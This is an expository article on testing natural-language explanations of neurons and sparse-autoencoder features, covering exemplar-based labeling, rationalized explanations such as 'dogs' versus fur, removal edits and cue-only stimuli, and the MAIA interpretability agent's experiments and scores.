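# Testing explanations of AI models by experiment: interpretability agents, concept-removing edits and cue-only stimuli

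## Why a familiar explanation can be wrong about a model

Automated interpretability is a branch of AI research in which one model describes, in ordinary language, what another model or some part of it responds to. Researchers need such descriptions because nobody writes the rules a neural network follows. Training sets millions or billions of numbers inside the network, and researchers can read every number without knowing what any of them stands for. A short description such as "responds to years" or "responds to dogs" would help people look for bias in a model, edit it or judge its safety, but only if the description is true of the model. A description can be clear, sensible and well matched to a page of examples without being true.

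### From responses to a sentence

The *subject model* is the model that researchers want to explain. A *unit* is any single number inside it whose response to an input they can measure. The simplest unit is a neuron, one of the network's basic computing elements. Its response is called its activation, which is high on some inputs and low or zero on others. Many neurons are hard to describe because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several concepts at once (*Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026).

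Researchers therefore often describe *features* instead. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity, a fixed pattern across many neurons. The strength of that pattern on a given input is again a single number, so a feature can serve as a unit. The usual tool for finding features is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes an autoencoder as a network trained to reproduce its own input. A sparse autoencoder is also penalized when too many of its internal elements are active together. When its input is a language model's activity, it has to rewrite each state as a sum of a few directions from a large stock, which *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) puts at tens of thousands or even millions.

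*DECODE* (2026) illustrates an autoencoder's output with two features, one active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", the other on "freind", "adress" and "recieve". A reader sees mathematics in the first list and misspelling in the second. The autoencoder is trained without labels, so somebody has to add these descriptions afterwards.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used a language model for that job in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They produced descriptions for about 300,000 neurons in their subject model, GPT-2 XL, a text model with 1.5 billion parameters. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the steps in *Automated Interpretability*. Bills and colleagues ran 50,000 texts through the subject model, recorded each neuron's activation on every token (a word or a piece of one) and kept the 20 texts with the strongest responses, called the neuron's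 *exemplars*. A second model, the *explainer*, received the exemplars with their activations and returned a short phrase. The explainer was GPT-4, which then also served as a "simulator", using the phrase to predict the neuron's activations on further text. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

This is still the standard procedure, now on a larger scale and with a wider sample. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) extended it from neurons to SAE features, and EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that describing 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with an open model as explainer, against roughly $200,000 with earlier methods. For image models, *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) tests text descriptions that a model wrote from the top-ranked images. In *Massive Activations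 Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the explainer is given up to ten top examples and five more from each quartile of the nonzero activations, so that weaker responses count too. All of these examples still come from existing text, and the unit was active on every one. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose a different method and complain that feature explanation still relies mainly on this kind of outside observation, which produces superficial explanations.

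### Rationalized, vague and incomplete explanations

The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) calls an explainer's phrase a hypothesis about the unit's behaviour. Such a hypothesis can be bad in more than one way.

A familiar explanation may be vague. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) found the words "related to" in more than 30% of the explanations from Bills and colleagues. One of them reads "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could mean all Italian food or only the things that go on a pizza. A vague explanation may well be correct, but no experiment can refute it until somebody makes it more specific. Bills and colleagues had seen part of this problem themselves, and they credit one member, Leo Gao, with first noticing that the explanations were too broad.

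An explanation may also be correct but incomplete, covering only some of the inputs that activate the unit. *Feature Visualization* (2017) shows a neuron in an image model that responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. Describing it as a detector of "animal faces" would leave out its response to cars.

A *rationalized explanation* fits people's expectations and the examples shown better than it fits the model. It names a *claimed concept*, such as dogs, when the unit responds to a *cue*, a simpler property that usually accompanies the concept, such as a texture, a background or a particular word. The explanation can be precise and match every example shown, but it wrongly implies that the unit will respond to a dog without the cue and won't respond to the cue without a dog.

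A familiar explanation of a model can be plausible without being faithful. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) defines *plausibility* as how convincing an explanation appears or how well it agrees with human reasoning, and *faithfulness* as how accurately it reflects the process inside the model. The paper covers the reasons that language models give for their own answers, but the distinction applies equally to descriptions of units. Researchers mostly measure plausibility by asking people for ratings or by comparing an explanation with one that a person wrote, and neither method involves the subject model. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) makes the same point about language models' explanations of human choices: "plausibility is not source tracking". A system can predict a choice and give a persuasive reason for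 it without having identified anything about its cause.

There is some reason to expect an explainer trained on human writing to produce rationalized explanations, which are plausible but unfaithful. EleutherAI reported, as a point in favour of the method, that its language models found explanations similar to those people find. This similarity helps when the subject model works with human categories, but when it doesn't, the explainer and the human reader are likely to make the same wrong guess, so the reader's agreement adds no evidence.

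### Dogs and fur

Suppose a unit in an image model has twenty exemplars, all photographs of dogs, and the explainer writes "dogs". The unit might instead respond to the texture of fur. Nearly every photographed dog has visible fur, so both hypotheses predict a strong response to all twenty pictures. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the exemplars should leave the odds between the hypotheses almost unchanged. Another hundred photographs of dogs would not help to tell the two hypotheses apart. The explainer chooses "dogs" because people describe pictures by the objects in them.

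The dog and fur hypotheses predict different responses to a hairless dog or a fur rug. If the dataset contains many furry things that are not dogs, some should appear among the exemplars and reveal that the cue is fur. If it contains few, they will not appear, and someone reading the list of exemplars cannot tell whether the dataset had many such things or few. Pictures of all four combinations (dog with fur, dog without fur, fur without dog, neither) would distinguish the hypotheses, but natural datasets seldom include dogs without fur or fur without dogs.

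*Feature Visualization* describes a real unit of this kind in GoogLeNet, an image classifier. The researchers started from random noise and adjusted an image step by step until it strongly activated the unit. The resulting image had eyes and downward-curving edges, which on their own would suggest that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. The researchers then synthesized several images, adding a term to the objective that pushed them to differ from one another. Some of these had no eyes and one had upward-curving edges, so fur texture was the better description. Photographs from the dataset broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate the unit.

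In this case, the misleading evidence was a synthesized image, and dataset examples helped to correct it because the dataset happened to contain such a spoon. The article is less favourable about dataset examples in general because, although they are realistic and show a unit's range, they mix what causes a response with what merely correlates with the cause.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls the underlying difficulty non-identifiability, which means that several incompatible explanations fit the observations equally well. The paper collects cases from across the field, including plausible-looking explanations of networks with random weights.

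### Early checks on labels made from exemplars

Two early studies showed how much a convincing set of examples can mislead. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. They compared the sentences that activated it most strongly in different datasets. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences were questions about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they opened with a date and reported a historical event. In a collection of novels, they described characters pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets. Anyone who had seen only one dataset would have had a clear and consistent explanation of the neuron.

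To find out how common this was, the researchers used four text collections with 624,712 sentences and had two annotators look for a shared pattern in each set of ten sentences. The annotators did not know whether a set held top-ranked or randomly drawn sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and in 14% of the sets of randomly drawn sentences. But both also found one in 82% of the sets for randomly chosen directions in the model's activity, which nobody had reason to think were meaningful. A pattern shared by the top-ranked sentences is therefore poor evidence that a neuron or direction encodes it. The average neuron showed about 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

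Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three sources. Each collection occupies its own region of BERT's activity, distinct enough that a simple linear classifier can tell from the activity which collection a sentence came from. Within a region, sentences on similar subjects lie close together, and the ten furthest along almost any direction are likely to be neighbours that share a topic. The annotators also contributed, because they differed in how readily they reported patterns. One reported 23 patterns in 40 directions, and another reported 40 patterns in 25.

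The researchers also counted how often a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation. This held for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single dataset, but for only 1.9% across all four datasets at once. Most of these patterns therefore depended on the dataset as well as the neuron. Still, 1.9% is far more than chance would produce, and the study does not conclude that directions in BERT are meaningless.

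Human annotators interpreted the neurons in that study, while Huang and colleagues tested explanations written by a language model. To focus on the explanations most likely to be good, they drew 300 at random from the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8 in the work of Bills and colleagues, the top 0.6% by GPT-4's own grading. They read each explanation strictly, as a claim that the neuron activates on every input that fits the description and on no others.

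The researchers checked the first half of that claim by having GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and write a sentence containing each. For the second half, they searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the description covered them. The neuron activated on 64% of the inputs that should have activated it (the precision), and the description covered 50% of the inputs that did (the recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, averaged 0.56, compared with zero for explanations paired with neurons at random. Within this top group, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, so it did not help identify the better explanations.

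Huang and colleagues show how a false explanation can score well. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" and the explainer writes "the years 2000 and 2001". The original score used ten texts, five with the strongest activations and five drawn at random, so it can detect the error only if one of the random texts contains "2001". If a fraction *p* of all texts contains "2001", the chance of detecting the error is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵, or roughly 5*p* for small *p*. If one text in a thousand contains it, the score would miss the error more than 99% of the time.

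The individual errors are more informative than the averages. One neuron was explained as responding to "days of the week", but it also activated consistently on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on". When it failed to activate on a day of the week, the "on" was missing. The neuron apparently responded to a grammatical position that weekdays often fill, rather than to weekdays themselves. Another neuron's explanation was "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". The researchers wrote pairs of sentences that differed in one adjective, such as "negligible impact" and "drastic impact", and the neuron responded similarly to large and small changes. They inspected 100 explanations with coverage errors by hand and found that at least six had this problem with opposites.

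Most of the activations that the explanations missed were of a different kind. They occurred on words that were unrelated to the description but formed a coherent group of their own, so those explanations were incomplete. The figures of 0.64 and 0.50 therefore measure unfaithfulness of every kind and give no separate rate for rationalized explanations. They also depend on counting any activation above zero. This tends to raise precision, because a faint response counts as a success, and to lower recall, because it includes weak activations, whereas Bills and colleagues had claimed to explain only a neuron's strongest ones.

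In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues tested whether the subject model uses the concept that the explanation names. They illustrate the method with years. Given "The year after 2023 is", a model should continue with 2024. An experimenter then replaces the activations of supposed "year" neurons with the values those neurons take on "The year after 2000 is". If the neurons carry the year, the model should now answer 2001. The actual tasks had the same form and included converting miles to kilometres, putting a verb into the past tense and naming a country's capital. On most of them, neurons selected by their GPT-4 explanations did about as well as neurons selected at random, and far worse than neurons selected because their activations tracked the relevant words. Explaining neurons individually may be part of the problem, since Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single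 neuron altered the model's behaviour.

Both studies concern old, small models, and Huang and colleagues warn against applying their results to other architectures. Neither study's numbers can serve as error rates for the explainers of 2026, although *DECODE* still describes explainers as prone to unfaithful explanations.

### Three ways to test by intervention

By swapping adjectives and transplanting activations, Huang and colleagues went beyond collecting examples and began to intervene on the model. Three kinds of test build on that step. An *interpretability agent* is a language model with tools that proposes an explanation, runs experiments on the subject model and revises the explanation based on the results. A *removal edit* takes the claimed concept out of an input but keeps the cues. If the model still responds, that counts against the explanation. A *cue-only stimulus* is an input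 created from scratch with the cues but without the claimed concept, such as a picture of fur with no animal in it.

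## Separating a concept from its cues

A simple notation helps in comparing a unit's responses to the four combinations of dog and fur. Let *c* stand for the claimed concept and *k* for the cue, each equal to 1 when it is present in an input and 0 when it is absent. Then *a*(*c*,*k*) is the unit's mean response to inputs of that kind. For a unit with the label "dogs" and the cue of fur, there are four such means:

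| | Fur present | Fur absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Dog present** | *a*(1,1): ordinary photographs of dogs | *a*(1,0): hairless dogs |
| **Dog absent** | *a*(0,1): fur with no dog | *a*(0,0): most other photographs |

A natural dataset mostly supplies *a*(1,1) and *a*(0,0), so researchers have to make inputs for the other two cells. A removal edit or a cue-only stimulus supplies *a*(0,1). A removal edit is a kind of *minimal edit*, which changes one property of an input and leaves the rest unchanged as far as possible. Another kind, the *cue-changing edit*, supplies *a*(1,0) by keeping the concept and altering the cue. Shaving the dog would be one example. For text, the usual method is paraphrasing, which changes a sentence's wording but keeps its meaning.

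### Concept effect, cue effect and interaction

Three differences between these means carry most of the information:

- concept effect = *a*(1,1) − *a*(0,1)
- cue effect = *a*(0,1) − *a*(0,0)
- interaction = *a*(1,1) − *a*(0,1) − *a*(1,0) + *a*(0,0)

The concept effect is how much the response falls when the dog is removed but the fur is kept. The cue effect is how much the response rises when fur is added without a dog. They add up to *a*(1,1) − *a*(0,0), the whole difference visible in natural data. The interaction is the effect of adding a dog when fur is present, minus its effect when fur is absent. It is zero if dog and fur contribute independently, positive if their combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects, and negative if it is smaller.

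The four units below are invented examples, and an explainer has labeled each of them "dogs". All four average 8.0 on furry dogs and 0.5 on pictures with neither dog nor fur, so we can't distinguish them using ordinary photographs.

| Invented unit | *a*(1,1) | *a*(0,1) | *a*(1,0) | *a*(0,0) | Interaction | Verdict on "dogs" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.0 | 7.1 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Wrong label: it responds to fur |
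| B | 8.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 6.3 | Joint dependence: dog and fur together |
| C | 8.0 | 1.0 | 7.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | Right label, as far as fur is concerned |
| D | 8.0 | 7.4 | 7.6 | 0.5 | −6.5 | Either suffices: dog or fur |

For unit A, fur alone accounts for 7.1 − 0.5 = 6.6 of the 7.5 difference, and the dog adds only 0.9. The interaction is close to zero (8.0 − 7.1 − 1.2 + 0.5 = 0.2). "Fur" is therefore a far better label than "dogs". *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, calls reliance on a cue harmful in this situation, where the cue alone can trigger a class even when the picture contains no object of that class.

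Unit B is easier to mislabel. Removing the dog lowers its response from 8.0 to 1.0, so a researcher who ran only that test would accept the label. But hairless dogs produce a response of only 1.2. The interaction of 6.3 shows that nearly all of the response requires both a dog and fur, so an accurate description would be "dogs with visible fur".

The pattern is easier to see in terms of necessary and sufficient causes, which *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021) applies to the features that networks learn. A high *a*(0,1) means that fur is sufficient for a strong response, and a low *a*(1,0) means that it is necessary. Fur is both necessary and sufficient for unit A, necessary but not sufficient for B, neither for C, and sufficient but not necessary for D. Removal edits and cue-only stimuli both measure only *a*(0,1), so even perfect ones cannot distinguish A from D or B from C.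 Distinguishing them requires a cue-changing edit, which measures *a*(1,0).

A feature should get a high-level label only if it responds the way unit C does. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) count a feature as a reasoning feature only if it responds to reasoning, ignores other text that merely contains phrases such as "therefore", and still responds when the reasoning is paraphrased. Such tests cover only the cues that somebody thought to vary, so unit C might still respond to collars or lawns.

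Joint dependence can be correct behaviour in a model. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish two kinds of feature that researchers often call spurious. The punctuation in a review has no bearing on whether the review is favourable, so a good model should ignore it. But even an ideal reader must rely on the word "not", whose effect depends on the rest of the sentence. A unit that combines "not" with its context would therefore show a large interaction even when it works correctly. In such a case, the explanation needs correcting, even though the model may be fine.

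A large interaction also doesn't prove that the unit computes "dog and fur". Many units stay at zero until their input passes a threshold. If a dog and fur each add 4 to the input, and the unit outputs whatever exceeds 4, then either one alone produces 0 and the two together produce 4. The interaction is 4, although the unit only adds its inputs and applies a threshold. "Responds to furry dogs" still predicts the responses correctly, but it reveals little about the mechanism. Psychologists have a related difficulty with this kind of layout, which they call a 2×2 factorial design. *How to test cognitive theory with fMRI* (2014) explains that even an ideal pattern of results that seems to reveal two separate processes in the brain can sometimes reflect varying demands on a single process. Adding more factors helps, because the single-process account then has to become more complicated to explain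 the results.

### How the mix of inputs changes the effect

In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) proposed a slightly different measure, the average change in a classifier's output when one switches the concept on or off and changes nothing else. This average covers inputs with and without the cue, in whatever proportion the collection contains them. For unit A the proportion hardly matters, because a dog adds 0.9 where there is fur and 0.7 where there is none. For unit B a dog adds 7.0 with fur and 0.7 without, so the average effect of "dog" would be 6.37 in a collection where 90% of the pictures contain fur and 3.85 in one where half do. When the concept and the cue interact this strongly, the average depends on the collection as much as on the unit.

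Goyal and colleagues also describe the opposite mistake, attributing a model's predictions to a cue that the model does not use. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using a dataset in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green, so the network could have relied on colour as a shortcut. But when they changed only the colour of the test bars, the network's predictions stayed the same, so colour had no effect. TCAV, an older method that depends on correlations, still gave colour a score of 1.0. A sceptic who concludes that the unit must detect fur because dogs and fur go together is therefore guessing, just as the explainer did.

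### Strong responses without specificity

Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Specificity*, applied this reasoning to the human brain, where researchers also name regions after the pictures that activate them most. Their system, BrainTRACE, generates pictures of a concept such as "person surfing". It fills the *a*(0,1) cell both by editing the surfing out of those pictures and by generating related scenes such as a beach, a wave or a man fishing. A separate model predicts how strongly each small volume of a person's visual cortex would respond to each picture.

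An earlier method, MindSimulator, identified a brain region for surfing based on strong responses alone. In the new test, that region responded about as strongly to pictures without surfing, probably because of the water, the people or their poses. Across 260 concepts in one subject, about 70% of the regions found with MindSimulator's approach failed in this way. This rate is based mainly on predicted brain responses, although Golbari and colleagues also checked their own regions against measured responses.

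The 70% depends partly on how BrainTRACE scores the edits. It compares each picture with whichever of its edits, up to ten, produces the highest response, and that response can remain high even if the edits work well on average. For instance, if the responses to ten edits follow a bell curve with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 2.0, the largest will average about 4.1. The related scenes also seem to account for more of the failures than the edits do. Among the 50 best-scoring concepts, averaged over four subjects, MindSimulator's regions scored −0.44 against generated related scenes and +0.23 against edits, where a negative score means that the region responded more to the alternatives than to the concept. BrainTRACE also has no pictures that keep the concept but remove a chosen cue, so a region that behaved like unit B would pass.

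### "Always", "mostly" and the size of an effect

Comparing a concept with its hardest alternative is suited to testing a strict claim. If the explanation "dogs" means that the unit responds to every dog, one clear picture of a dog that doesn't activate the unit refutes it. The measurement doesn't need to be repeated, because a network normally gives the same activation for the same input. Huang and colleagues read the explanations in their study in this strict sense.

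If "dogs" means that the unit responds to most dogs, the label is a claim about a rate, and one failure is weak evidence against it. If the true rate is 90%, a random sample of 20 dogs has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of including at least one failure, so even a correct label would usually have a counterexample in the sample. Twelve failures in 20 would be strong evidence against a 90% rate, because the chance of so many is below one in a million. The sample has to be random because a researcher or an agent that searches for failures and finds three learns little about how common they are.

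Claims about "mostly" therefore call for a comparison of averages, and the raw difference is hard to judge without knowing how much responses vary from one input to the next. *Cohen's d* divides the difference between two means by their pooled standard deviation:

*d* = (mean₁ − mean₂) / *s*, where *s*² = [(*n*₁ − 1)*s*₁² + (*n*₂ − 1)*s*₂²] / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ − 2)

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of inputs in the two groups, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of the groups' responses. Ma and colleagues follow the convention that 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

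In the example of unit A, the 50 photographs of dogs and the 50 removal edits both have a standard deviation of 3.0. The pooled value is also 3.0, so the concept effect is small, at *d* = 0.9/3.0 = 0.3. For the cue effect, if 50 pictures with neither dog nor fur have a standard deviation of 1.0, the pooled value is √[(9 + 1)/2], or about 2.24, and *d* = 6.6/2.24, or about 2.9.

A concept can have a large *d* and still explain only a small part of the response. If the standard deviation had been 0.9 among both the dog pictures and their edits, the concept effect would have been *d* = 1.0, which is large by the usual convention, but the dog would still have contributed only 12% of the 7.5 difference. *d* also depends on which standard deviation is used. Because every edit has its own original, a researcher may prefer to divide by the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. If that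 were 0.3, the same 50 pairs that gave *d* = 0.3 would give *d* = 3.0. Values of *d* from two studies are comparable only if both used the same kind of standard deviation.

### When the cues are parts of the concept

Fur is easy to treat as a cue because a hairless dog is still a dog, but a dog's outline is harder to classify. If a unit responds to dog-shaped silhouettes, one researcher may say that it detects a shape that usually accompanies dogs, and another that it recognizes dogs by their shape, much as people do, even though they agree on every measurement. If a researcher counts the fur, outline, face and legs all as cues, an edit that keeps all of them leaves the dog in the picture. No dataset or editing tool could then fill the *a*(0,1) cell, because its definition is contradictory.

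In philosophy, a property supervenes on others if it cannot change unless they do. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, argues that such a property can still be a cause, and that arguments to the contrary rest on mistakes about what may be held fixed. By the same reasoning, a unit could be a true dog detector even though no edit can remove the dog and keep everything that makes it a dog. *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) raises a related objection to causal diagrams in fairness research. It argues that a diagram with separate arrows from sex to choice of university department and to career objectives implies that sex exists apart from patterns in those choices and objectives, and would keep its causal powers if the patterns disappeared.

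Even where removal is possible, "remove the dog" may not describe a single change. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, gives the example of total cholesterol, which has two main components with opposite effects on heart disease. The effect of changing the total has no definite size until someone specifies which component changes. Similarly, an editor who removes a dog may replace it with a cat, a sofa or bare grass. If a unit responds to four-legged animals, its activation would stay high with the cat and fall with the grass, and averaging the two results would hide what the unit responds to.

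Editing a concept also requires deciding what else should change with it. In *Counterfactual Image Editing*, Pan and Bareinboim (2024) consider whether a young man's hair should turn grey when a photograph of him is edited to make him old. They construct two models of how faces and hair colour arise, both of which fit the same images and labels exactly. In one, the hair turns grey with a probability of 0.4, and in the other it never does. They prove that images and labels alone are almost never enough to settle such a question, a problem separate from the mistakes that editing tools make. In practice, they let the user name a "care set" of features that must respond correctly to the edit, and let the others vary.

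For some concepts, a stimulus can hold nearly all the cues fixed. In *Perceiving animacy in 'identical' images*, Boger and Firestone (2026) used generated pictures whose pixels look like a dog one way up and like a boot when rotated. People found a target 108 milliseconds faster when it was an animal among objects, or an object among animals, than when the display contained only animals or only objects. Blank silhouettes produced no such advantage, so orientation cannot explain it. Boger and Firestone conclude that human vision represents animacy itself, beyond textures and curves, though they grant that "natural or man-made" would divide their pictures in the same way. The brain also responds to the cues. *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space* describes "texforms", distorted images that keep the texture and rough form of an animal or object but that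 people cannot recognize. They still evoke the same large-scale division of visual cortex into areas that prefer animals and areas that prefer objects.

Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024), in *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, report that human visual cortex groups toys shaped like animals with animals, while a standard image network, AlexNet, groups them with objects. Further training with different labels moved the network's grouping in either direction. If a researcher tests a unit's label, "animals", with a plush dog and the unit responds strongly, the result counts against the label only if the researcher's definition of "animal" excludes plush dogs. Researchers have to settle the definition before they see the response. Otherwise, they can rescue almost any label by reclassifying the counterexample.

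## An agent that experiments on units in image models

Testing a unit's label involves thinking of a rival explanation, making images that datasets lack, and measuring the unit's response to them. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAIA, a system in which a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) does all three.

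### Programs, pictures and a log

MAIA runs on GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023. GPT-4V receives the manual for a small programming interface and then a task, such as describing what unit 122 in a certain layer responds to. It writes a short Python program, and an interpreter runs the program and returns the results as numbers and pictures. GPT-4V can then revise its hypothesis and write another program, and the cycle repeats until it gives an answer.

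One half of the interface, called System, connects to the subject model. A program specifies a model, a layer and a unit, and then submits a list of images. For each image, System returns the unit's highest activation across the image and a copy of the image darkened except for the region that activates the unit most strongly.

The other half, called Tools, is for running experiments. One tool finds the unit's exemplars, the 15 images in the ImageNet validation set that activate it most strongly. MAIA often starts with this tool but doesn't have to. A second tool generates pictures from text with Stable Diffusion v1.5. A third generates a picture and then uses the model InstructPix2Pix to edit it according to a written instruction, which gives a pair of images, the original and the edited version. The instruction "replace the dog with a lion" makes the pair a removal edit for the concept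 "dog".

MAIA can also ask a new instance of GPT-4V, which has no record of the earlier experiments, to describe the bright region of each picture or summarize what several pictures have in common. Rott Shaham and colleagues added this option to limit confirmation bias, because a model already testing for bow ties may report them in an ambiguous picture. This safeguard covers only the descriptions, since the GPT-4V instance running the experiments still chooses which pictures to make, whether to request a description and what to conclude.

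Finally, MAIA chooses which results to record in a log, and later programs can use only those results. After MAIA has looked at the exemplars, the log can also include an instruction to keep experimenting if the unit's activation on the new pictures is below a threshold. When MAIA has finished, it writes a long description of the unit and a short label.

MAIA's scores partly reflect the weaknesses of GPT-4V, Stable Diffusion v1.5 and InstructPix2Pix, which date from 2022 and 2023. Later work has reused MAIA's design with other models. SAIA, the agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), has an interface based on MAIA's and can use newer models. *AnyBottle* (2026) gives a compact version of MAIA's prompt to small vision-language models that run locally, and has them give a final label after 25 rounds.

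### The bow tie

MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes how MAIA investigated one unit. The unit's exemplars were people in formal clothes and close-ups of their chins and necks. MAIA proposed that the unit might be responding to facial expressions, chins or neckties. The exemplars were not enough to determine which, because a photograph of a necktie usually includes the wearer's chin. MAIA therefore generated and edited pictures to test each hypothesis separately. In one experiment, adding a bow tie to a human face increased the unit's response.

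If the claimed concept is the bow tie and the cue is a human face, this edit compares *a*(1,1) with *a*(0,1), so it measures the concept effect. The face is in both images, so it cannot explain the increase. Rott Shaham and colleagues also show MAIA generating bow ties on a child and on a pet. The pet image has the tie but no human face, so it is an example of *a*(1,0), the cell that removal edits cannot fill.

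These tests don't rule out some other explanations. A unit that responds to any small, dark, symmetrical shape below a head would also respond to the bow tie on the face, the child and the pet. To rule that out, MAIA would have to generate an image of such a shape that isn't a tie, perhaps a brooch or a moth. It may have done so, because the project's website, MIT CSAIL's *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), describes the experiments shown as excerpts from longer runs.

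### Predicting which pictures will excite a unit

Nobody knows the correct description of a unit in a trained network, so Rott Shaham and colleagues scored descriptions by how well they predicted the unit's responses to new pictures. They sampled 100 units from each of three models: ResNet-152, an image classifier; DINO, which learned from images without labels; and the image-processing half of CLIP, which learned to match images with text.

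MAIA was compared with MILAN, a 2022 captioning model trained on people's descriptions of units, and with eight interpretability researchers. MILAN labels a unit in one pass from its exemplars and runs no experiments. The researchers used MAIA's tools on a quarter of the units. They typically needed seven interactions with a unit, and as many as 39 for the hardest ones.

The scoring has four steps:

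1. For each description of a unit, GPT-4 writes seven prompts for pictures that should excite the unit and seven for unrelated, "neutral" pictures. For "intricate masks", the first group might include a Venetian mask and the second a red bus.
2. The prompts from all three methods go into one pool of 42.
3. For each description, another instance of GPT-4 picks the seven prompts in the pool that fit it best and the seven that fit it least.
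4. An image generator, DALL-E 3, makes the pictures, and the researchers compare the unit's average activation on the two sets.

Pooling the prompts helps expose incomplete descriptions. Suppose a unit responds to trains and dogs, but one method's description mentions only trains. If another method contributed a prompt about dogs, GPT-4 may choose it as a neutral prompt for "trains", and the unit's high activation will then count against that description. If no method noticed the dogs, the pool will probably contain no such prompt. Rott Shaham and colleagues therefore say that the protocol mainly discriminates between labelling methods, so a high score does not show that a description is right.

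In ResNet-152, pictures that should excite a unit according to MAIA's descriptions produced an average activation of 3.50, compared with 1.33 for neutral pictures. The averages were 2.99 and 1.42 with MILAN's descriptions, and 4.15 and 1.34 with the experts'. In CLIP, pictures that should excite a unit averaged 3.41 with MAIA's descriptions, higher than with MILAN's (2.79) or the experts' (3.29).

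### Artificial units with a known answer

To test the agent's explanations against known answers, Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 "synthetic neurons". Each is a program that looks for a chosen concept in a picture and returns a confidence score for its presence. It combines Grounded DINO, which locates whatever a phrase names, with SAM, which outlines it. About half of these units detect a single concept, such as stripes. Others respond to either of two concepts, such as trains or instruments. A third kind responds to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog only with a leash, which is the same kind of joint dependence as unit B's in the invented examples.

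People recruited online saw the true label beside two descriptions and chose the better match. For a unit that detected tails, the choice might be between "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals". They preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's 73% of the time and to the experts' 53% of the time. They preferred the experts' descriptions to MILAN's 83% of the time.

The 53% is best read as a tie. The experts described a quarter of the units, about 21, and ten judges made each comparison, so there were roughly 210 judgments. Even if the judgments were all independent, the 95% margin of error would be about seven percentage points, far wider than the 0.1 points that Rott Shaham and colleagues report. MAIA's lead over MILAN rests on about 850 judgments and is much too large to be chance. But a preference shows only which description is closer to the truth. Judges would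 prefer "dogs" to "circular objects" for the dog-and-leash unit, even though "dogs" misses the leash. The overall percentages also combine all three kinds of unit.

These units are also a weak test for rationalized explanations. Rott Shaham and colleagues took the concepts from people's descriptions of real units, keeping only those the detector could find reliably. The right answer is therefore always something people readily name, so an explainer's bias towards familiar concepts helps it. The researchers acknowledge that they could not build units for edge detection, or for the wheel-and-spoke pattern that flower petals share with bicycle tyres. A familiar label such as "flowers" is most likely to mislead on units like these.

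### How much the experiments add

MAIA runs experiments, which MILAN does not, and it uses a much more capable model. To separate the effects of these two differences, Rott Shaham and colleagues removed tools from MAIA and scored the resulting descriptions on the units that the experts had labelled. The table gives the gap between average activations on the exciting and the neutral pictures.

| Source of MAIA's pictures | ResNet-152 | DINO | CLIP |
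|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet exemplars only | 1.99 | 1.85 | 0.44 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 2.23 | 2.21 | 1.87 |
| DALL-E 3 | 3.11 | 2.15 | 2.44 |

Generated pictures made a large difference in CLIP. In ResNet-152, Stable Diffusion widened the gap by only 0.24 compared with exemplars alone, so much of MAIA's advantage over MILAN there may come from GPT-4V interpreting the same kind of evidence better. DALL-E 3 improved results further in ResNet-152 and CLIP but not in DINO. Rott Shaham and colleagues infer that MAIA is limited more by its tools than by its ability to use them. However, DALL-E 3 also made the pictures for the final scoring, and some of the improvement could arise because an agent that has experimented with one generator's style may write descriptions that suit that generator.

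A second experiment, which directly concerns cues, gives clearer evidence that experimenting helps. The researchers trained a small classifier, ResNet-18, on pictures from the Spawrious benchmark in which each of four dog breeds usually appeared against its own background, such as snow or desert. The test pictures changed the pairings, so a classifier that had learned to recognize snow instead of a breed would fail. The full classifier, with 512 units in its last layer, classified 73.1% of the test pictures correctly.

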